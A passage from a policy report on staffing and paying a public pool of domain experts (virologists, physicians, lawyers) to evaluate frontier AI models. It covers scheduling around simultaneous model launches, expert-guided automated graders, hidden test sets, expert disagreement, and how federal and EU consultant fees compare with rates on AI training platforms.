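A smaller military study from the same autumn shows more clearly what clinicians contribute. In *Prompting Pro Tips! Best Practices for Generating Clinical Narrative Summaries*, Thota, Alt and colleagues (2026) had volunteer clinicians judge eight models' summaries of eight clinical cases. The models followed instructions 64% of the time whether the prompt was detailed or vague. But the clinicians considered only 39% of the summaries from detailed prompts clinically adequate, and 9% of those from vague ones. The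 detailed prompts also led to more invented facts and more bias. These models are now two years old, so we can learn little about current ones from their scores. The useful result is the gap between following instructions and being clinically adequate, since a reader without medical training might well have checked only whether the models followed instructions.

A shared pool would have more trouble gathering 200 clinicians than the Defense Department did. The department didn't have to persuade 200 outside employers, and it had no release date to meet because it was testing models that were already popular.

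### Notice, employers and simultaneous launches

Most outside experts need their employer's permission, and a hospital may have to rearrange a doctor's shifts weeks ahead. A pool can partly solve this by asking each employer, when an expert joins, to sign an agreement on how many days the expert may give and how much notice the employer needs. Any security clearance also has to be in place by the time the expert joins, because vetting takes months.

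Testing windows can be shorter than the notice an expert needs. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI for their investigation in mid-2026, so an expert who needed two weeks' notice would have missed it.

Developers also tend to launch models close together. Google's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to the references in Chandra and colleagues. The sizing formula uses yearly totals, so it treats demand as even across the year and doesn't account for these clusters.

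Suppose one in three members has 15 hours free in any given fortnight. A list of 360 names, spread evenly over four fields, would include 90 virologists. At the UN's response rate, about 50 of them would reply, and about 17 of those would be free. Google and OpenAI together would need 20 virologists. A list of 640 names would have about 30 free virologists, enough for both companies, before excluding anyone with a conflict of interest.

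The pool could also pay a few members in each field to keep particular fortnights free, as hospitals pay doctors to be on call. Developers could help by telling the operator their planned release dates in confidence, though those dates often change. The most reliable remedy is for experts to do as much of their work as possible before the model arrives.

### Automated graders

Some people expect AI to reduce the need for experts by grading answers in their place. In October 2026 the company Forum AI published a detailed account of an attempt to build such a grader, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The team first interviewed senior practitioners about real AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds, and turned the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of answers,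 and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Engineers then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels, and tested it on examples they had held back.

In the first application, which was news, Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between two experts with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored the AI judge with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge applies a label wrongly or misses one that applies.

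| What they judged | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge against the settled expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source an answer cites | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two measures are on different scales, so the judge's 0.86 on neutrality doesn't mean it was more reliable than the experts, who scored 0.72. The experts' agreement on political lean was also just below the team's minimum of 0.67.

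Goldfarb and colleagues argue that the experts' reasoning explains why the expert-guided judge did better. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ways of rating sources without expert standards. On a scale where 0 is chance, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 at spotting bad sources, Codex 0.30 and Claude Code 0.03. The comparison favours the expert-guided judge because it had learned the experts' categories, while the agents had no labelled examples and only one round of revision. Even the expert-guided judge's rankings of whole answers by source quality had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' rankings.

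Strong models may need less guidance than this suggests. *InsightPro*, a November 2026 paper on AI-generated research ideas, had three experts score 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. The exception was scientific soundness, where the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. The experts also disagreed most about soundness. An evaluator would probably want a virologist most for judging soundness.

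An AI grader could therefore save many hours of routine grading, but it wouldn't write the questions or provide a human baseline, and building the grader also takes experts. Forum AI spent several hundred hours on interviews across several fields, and its standards and network of experts have to be rebuilt for each new field. Forum AI's expert-guided judge used Claude Code, so an evaluator of Anthropic's models would want a judge that ran on something else.

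### Hidden test sets

Reusing experts' questions could save more time than automating their grading. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched on 27 July 2026. Researchers and domain experts give NIST original data and tasks. NIST keeps the material hidden from developers, runs leading models on it and tells the contributors how the models compare. Developers can also submit their own models. A geneticist who contributes questions once could therefore help test dozens of models without being available for any of the tests.

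The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. It is due to expand in four phases, the first of which accepts only a few outside models and tasks. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warns against drawing strong conclusions from early results based on so few tests.

Even hidden questions become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer reveal anything about what new models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risks. A pool would therefore have to keep writing new questions, and it would need its best experts to write them because easy questions lose their value first.

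### When experts are wrong or disagree

Experts also make mistakes in the answers they supply. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for their hardest problems with unpublished, easily checked answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3, though a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Several of the 49 first appeared to be failures because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors, which Chandra and colleagues found when they went back to the contributors. In every such case, the model's answer matched the corrected one.

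An evaluator that trusted the original solutions would have underestimated the model. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the same mistake could make a model look safer than it is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026) suggests the problem is wider. According to its subtitle, expert re-grading revealed "broken evaluations" and showed that leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated.

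Checking only the answers on which the model and the expert disagree is efficient, but it misses mistakes that both make. Shared mistakes are more likely when experts use AI to prepare their solutions, as some of the physicists did. A second expert should therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which the model and the first expert agree.

Some questions have no answer key to correct. In TASTE, researchers' first preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after talking to a colleague, and fewer than one in five preferences met that condition. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points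 apart on a five-point scale. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated that humans agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

The 77% thus applies to relatively clear cases, and it measures agreement with other researchers, who may all be wrong. Predicting which research will pay off is also unusually subjective. Virologists probably agree more often on whether a protocol step would work, though they may disagree about how much it would help a novice. On questions like that, one expert's opinion is weak evidence, and the evaluator should report how much the experts disagreed as well as their average.

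### Where members' hours should go

Pool members should spend more of their time preparing tests and less grading every answer. One expert writes a question, and a second answers it without seeing the first expert's solution. If their answers differ, a third can decide or discard the question. Once the model is ready to test, an automated grader can handle the routine answers while members red-team the model, regrade a sample and review disputed cases. For matters of judgment, each member should record their opinion and confidence independently before any discussion. Discussion took TASTE's researchers an extra hour for every 90 minutes of individual work, so it makes sense to save it for cases that could change the result.

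This would make the pool much smaller. Suppose members write three new tests a year in each of the four fields, and each test takes 150 hours to build and 50 to check. That work takes 2,400 hours a year. If two experts per field also spend 15 hours each on every one of the 36 evaluations, they add 4,320 hours. The combined 6,720 hours would require 112 working members, less than a third of the original 360. At the UN's response rate, the operator would have to recruit about 200 people.

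A list of 200 names would have about nine free experts per field in a typical fortnight, and two simultaneous launches would need only four of them. There would be no such margin if a model turned out to be dangerous in a field for which the pool has no test. The operator would then need a larger group of specialists within days, so it should list some experts in fields it doesn't yet test and contact them at least once a year to check who still answers.

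## Whether a public pool can match industry pay

AI companies have raised the price of expert time, so a public pool may struggle to offer fees that attract hundreds of specialists. The difficulty depends on whom the pool is trying to recruit, because full-time AI researchers and specialists who sell a few hours a week belong to different markets.

### Salaries and hourly fees

Arguments about public pay usually start with AI researchers' salaries. Mahmood mentions reported offers from Meta of up to $1.5 billion and puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at more than $500,000 a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often get twice the ceiling on most federal salaries, and senior researchers get five times the ceiling or more. The ceiling is $197,200 in 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), so these multiples come to about $394,000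 and $986,000.

A government would struggle to match industry salaries if it hired domain experts full-time. But a virologist with a university post already has a salary and would work for the pool for perhaps 60 hours a year, so she will mainly compare its fee with what else she could earn in those hours.

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI now recruit domain experts on hourly contracts, mostly to write and grade material for training models. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. In October recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

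Most advertised rates are much lower. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, compares rates on platforms' job boards on 4 December 2026 for roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Across all platforms, the median was $90 for science and mathematics, and the same for red-teaming. For all AI training work, including jobs that need no specialist knowledge, the same site's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50.

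Physicians and senior scientists can usually get more than the median. About a year ago, Mercor's *Medical Expert* offered physicians $130 to $150 an hour, plus a $30 bonus for the best performers. In January Mercor offered emergency physicians $100 to $200, while Outlier, Scale AI's platform, advertised up to $120 in *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026). USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity* (2026) describes a project, recruited by Handshake AI, that paid science professors and postdocs $160 to $185 an hour to check how well a model understood their published papers.

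### What public bodies pay

US agencies can pay the outside experts and consultants they appoint only up to a daily limit. OPM sets it at the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the main federal pay scale, without the supplement for expensive cities. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists this year's limit as $629.84, or $78.73 an hour over an eight-hour day. NIST suggests that managers start at the bottom step of a grade, which is $60.56 an hour for GS-15, and pay more only if they can document the appointee's private-sector salary. The same limit covers special government employees appointed as consultants, so a pool member who worked the full 130 days would earn at most about $82,000.

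The European Commission pays experts €450 a day, or about €56 an hour, according to its *Contracts*. The regulation on the EU's Scientific Panel gives no amount, but it refers to an article of the EU's financial rules. *Experts*, from the Commission's climate and infrastructure agency, CINEA, gives €450 as the daily maximum under that article, so the panel's rapporteurs and contributors probably get no more than that.

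Full-time public salaries are higher than these fees but still far below developers' pay. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000. The proposed National AI Laboratory wouldn't have to follow the federal pay scale. But the Software Engineering Institute, an existing research centre of the same kind, spends only about $186,000 per employee in total, including buildings and equipment, so its average salary must be lower than that.

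The hourly figures in the table are salaries divided by 2,087 hours, the federal government's figure for a working year, and converted at assumed rates of $1.15 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound.

| Who pays | Whom | Basis | Per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters for AI companies | Civil rights attorneys | Hourly fee | Up to $400 | October 2026 |
| Surge AI | Specialists in law, medicine and finance | Median hourly fee | $300 | December 2026 |
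| Handshake AI | Science professors and postdocs | Hourly fee | $160–185 | January 2026 |
| Mercor | Emergency physicians | Hourly fee | $100–200 | January 2026 |
| Outlier (Scale AI) | Radiologists | Hourly fee | Up to $120 | January 2026 |
| All tracked platforms | Scientists and red-teamers | Median hourly fee | $90 | December 2026 |
| US agencies | Appointed experts and consultants | Maximum daily fee | $79 | 2026 |
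| European Commission | Outside experts | Daily fee | $65 | Undated |
| AI industry | Median software engineer | Salary | $240 or more | March 2026 |
| US agencies | Most staff | Maximum salary | $94 | 2026 |
| Software Engineering Institute | Average employee | Total budget per head | $89 | Undated |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical staff | Salary | $40–90 | 2025 |

The federal maximum is therefore close to the middle of the market for scientists. It is a little over half of what Mercor offered physicians a year ago and a fifth of the top rate for lawyers. It is also less than many doctors earn at their regular jobs. Mercor's *Physician* offers $128 an hour for answering a survey, which the company set to match physicians' expected hourly wage.

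Some evaluators already recruit experts for less than the federal maximum. The flat fees for the ABC-Bench baseline came to about $39 an hour, and DeepFact paid its doctoral students about $30 an hour. A pool that needs experienced toxicologists at short notice will probably have to pay more.

### The price of 21,600 hours

The larger sizing example in the previous section needed 21,600 hours a year from 360 working members. The fees would come to $1.7 million at the federal maximum, or $3.24 million at $150 an hour, a reasonable market rate for physicians and professors. The table also shows the cost if every member earned as much as the best-paid lawyers, and if the pool paid each member a $5,000 annual retainer to keep some time free.

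| Hourly rate | Fees a year | Fees plus retainers |
|---|---|---|
| $78.73 (federal maximum) | $1.70 million | $3.50 million |
| $150 (market) | $3.24 million | $5.04 million |
| $400 (top of the market) | $8.64 million | $10.44 million |

At the Commission's rate, the same work would take 2,700 full days and cost about €1.2 million.

The operator would also need staff. Ten people at the Software Engineering Institute's average cost would add $1.9 million a year, bringing the total for the market-rate version with retainers to about $6.9 million. That is about 7% of the $100 million a year the draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI, and about 8% of the British institute's budget. Security clearances and laboratory work would cost extra.

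A sum of $6.9 million is trivial for the AI industry. Mercor pays its contractors that much in three and a half days, and a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, the upper threshold in the FRONTIER Act, takes it in in about 12 hours. The pool would cost less if members spent most of their time preparing tests, as the previous section recommends. Fees for the 6,720 hours in that version would be about $1 million at the market rate.

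The rules on individual pay are a much tighter constraint than the total cost. Raising the whole pool from the federal maximum to $150 an hour would cost about $1.5 million a year, which Congress could easily provide. But CAISI still could not pay an appointed physician $150 an hour for a full day's work without exceeding the daily limit.

The Department of Commerce's *Expert and consultant pay* explains that a consultant on a daily rate gets the full amount however many hours she works. At the maximum daily rate, a physician who grades answers for four hours earns $157 an hour, while one who works 12 hours during a launch earns $52. CAISI, which is part of the department, could therefore reach the market rate by scheduling half-days. Four hours is a sensible length for careful grading, but an agency that scheduled all its work this way might struggle to justify it to an auditor. The Commission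 pays by the half-day, so its experts would earn only €225 for the same four hours.

### What members give up

A member who earned the federal maximum instead of $150 an hour would lose only about $4,300 over 60 hours of work a year. A ban on outside work could cost her far more.

Handshake AI wanted its professors to work about ten hours a week. A professor who did that for 40 weeks, at the middle of the advertised pay range, would earn $69,000. If a pool disqualified people who do this work, she would have to give up that income to join. Working 60 hours for the pool instead would free most of those hours, but even at $400 an hour it would replace only about a third of the money.

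Compensating all 360 members on that scale would cost nearly $25 million a year. The actual cost would be much lower because most virologists have no such contract to give up. Still, a strict ban is the most likely way for total cost to become a serious obstacle, and the cost will rise as more experts take this kind of work. Experts already make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS.

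It would be cheaper to let members keep their outside work and sit out tests of the developers they work for. But members may not know which developers those are. Mercor, for example, described the client its physicians would work for only as "a leading AI lab". The pool's operator would have to ask Mercor for the name in confidence, or treat those physicians as if they had ties to every developer.

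Another deterrent is having to sell shares, which Mahmood lists among the reasons AI experts with private-sector experience hesitate to join the government. This matters less to most domain experts, who have never owned a developer's stock options, but it could still cost some of them more than they would earn. Suppose a chemist has $50,000 of shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and $40,000 of that is profit. If she has to sell, she would owe $6,000 in tax at a 15% rate, more than her maximum federal fee of about $4,700 for 60 hours. US law lets many regular officials defer this tax when ethics rules force them to sell, but not special government employees.

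Experts usually aren't paid for the time they spend on paperwork. DataAnnotation's *Train AI on Clinical Reasoning* advertises a 30-minute assessment for clinicians and doesn't ask for a CV. Applicants to the EU panel had to send a CV, a declaration of interests and up to two pages on their motivation, and the European Commission rejects anyone who leaves the declaration incomplete. A pool has good reason to ask for a declaration, but if its forms take a member eight unpaid hours a year on top of 60 paid ones, the federal maximum effectively falls from $79 to about $69 an hour.

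Industry also pays faster. Mercor and DataAnnotation promise weekly payment, and so does Outlier's *Your Medical Expertise Belongs at the Forefront of AI*. Experts who work for the European Commission wait for an invitation to request their money and have 30 days to reply. The Commission has 30 days to pay once the request is complete. Experts also can't start work until both sides have signed a contract, and they have to keep their records for two years after the last payment. Waiting a month or two for payment may bother a freelancer or a junior doctor more than a tenured professor.

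### Why some experts would accept less

Many people are interested in public work that pays less than industry. According to Mahmood, the US Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for cohorts of 1,000. This is weak evidence, since registering interest takes a few minutes and the fellows receive a full-time salary.

The EU panel is a closer comparison. Hundreds of people applied for its 60 seats, even though members get a fee of €450 a day for only some of their tasks. The European Commission also expected them to attend meetings consistently, prepare for them and comment on documents. Yoshua Bengio joined the panel, probably for reasons other than the fee.

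Prestige is probably part of the attraction. The University of Cambridge publicised its researchers' appointments, which suggests that universities value the seats too. But prestige would be much less effective for recruiting several hundred people to grade unlabelled answers without public credit.

The pool could offer academics authorship instead. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite drastically lower salaries, because they want more research freedom. A toxicologist who helps write a test could co-author the published results, which would count towards her academic career and cost the pool nothing. The offer is much weaker for confidential or classified tests.

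Access to AI models helps a pool recruit experts only if the models are hard to get elsewhere. Outlier already gives its experts free use of leading models, which it values at more than $200 a month. A pool could offer a look at unreleased models or a developer's safety tests, but it would have to limit this to a few members, and many physicians might not care about it.

The wish to be useful may motivate more people, but companies appeal to it too. DataAnnotation tells clinicians that their corrections prevent medical errors on a large scale. Government work also has a poor reputation in some respects. Mahmood cites a survey in which only 47% of federal workers thought the government meaningfully recognised differences in performance.

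Recruitment figures are also weak evidence of whether people will keep participating. In the sizing example, each member would work on about four evaluations a year, at 15 hours each, and someone who accepts a low fee for the first might not accept it for the fourth. Nearly half of the UN's listed experts were out of contact, and Müller partly blames low pay for the shortage of grant reviewers.

### Ways to close the gap

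Congress could lift the American limit by adding one sentence to the law that funds CAISI, because OPM's guidance allows an agency to pay more if an appropriation or another law specifically authorises it. That sentence could let CAISI pay outside experts the market rate for their field. Congress should avoid setting a dollar amount, because market rates vary widely between fields and could change within a year. It could instead tell CAISI to publish a yearly survey of fees and set its own rates near the median.

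Mahmood suggests a more limited exception that would let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal hiring and pay rules. Twenty people could lead the tests in each field, but they couldn't do the work of 360. Ordinary bonuses wouldn't raise pay past the overall federal maximum, $250,600 in 2025, but another existing tool, "critical position pay", lets agencies exceed it for particular posts. This could help CAISI hire the permanent staff who would run a pool.

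A non-profit could pay market rates without a new law, because the daily limit applies to consultants whom an agency appoints. If CAISI bought an evaluation from a non-profit, the non-profit could hire the physicians and set their fees. A 25% charge for overheads would add about $800,000 to the $3.24 million in market-rate fees. The Commission could do much the same by buying evaluations through ordinary procurement. The main drawback is that the non-profit would depend on winning the next contract, as evaluators hired by developers do now. The contract should therefore last several years and guarantee the right to publish.

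Retainers can raise part-time members' hourly pay substantially because each member works so few hours. A $5,000 retainer adds $83 an hour over 60 hours of work, which would bring someone on the federal maximum to $162 an hour. A US agency probably couldn't pay a retainer to an appointed consultant, because the law limits the consultant's pay for each day, but a non-profit could pay one.

But paying every member a retainer would be wasteful, so the pool could pay only an on-call group, starting with ten people in each of the four fields, at a cost of $200,000 a year. Its members would have to answer any request within two days, and those who repeatedly turned down work would lose the retainer. This would test whether retainers improve availability before the pool offered them more widely.

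A public pool could also pay the expert's university. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US agency can reimburse a university for a borrowed professor's salary. Sixty hours is about 3% of a working year, so a professor who earns $180,000 would cost the agency about $5,200 plus benefits. She would earn nothing extra, but with her department's agreement she could do the work during the week instead of on weekends. Some busy academics would prefer that to a fee.

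A separate agreement for every 60-hour member would create too much paperwork. The arrangement makes more sense for people who lead tests and need a day a week for the work. That day would cost about $36,000 a year for the same professor. The arrangement would need different rules in Europe because experts on the Commission's usual contracts work as individuals, according to CINEA.

The quickest way to start would be for a non-profit to run the pool, pay members about $150 an hour within a week of their work, and offer retainers to the small on-call group. The non-profit should restrict outside work only where a real conflict of interest requires it, since a broad ban could cost members more income than a generous fee would provide.

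The pool would still lose some lawyers to companies that pay $400 an hour. Matching that rate for all 5,400 hours of legal work in the example would cost $2.16 million a year, compared with $810,000 at $150 an hour. The pool would do better to hire law professors and retired judges, who may be willing to work for less, and reserve the higher rate for questions that only a practising specialist can answer.
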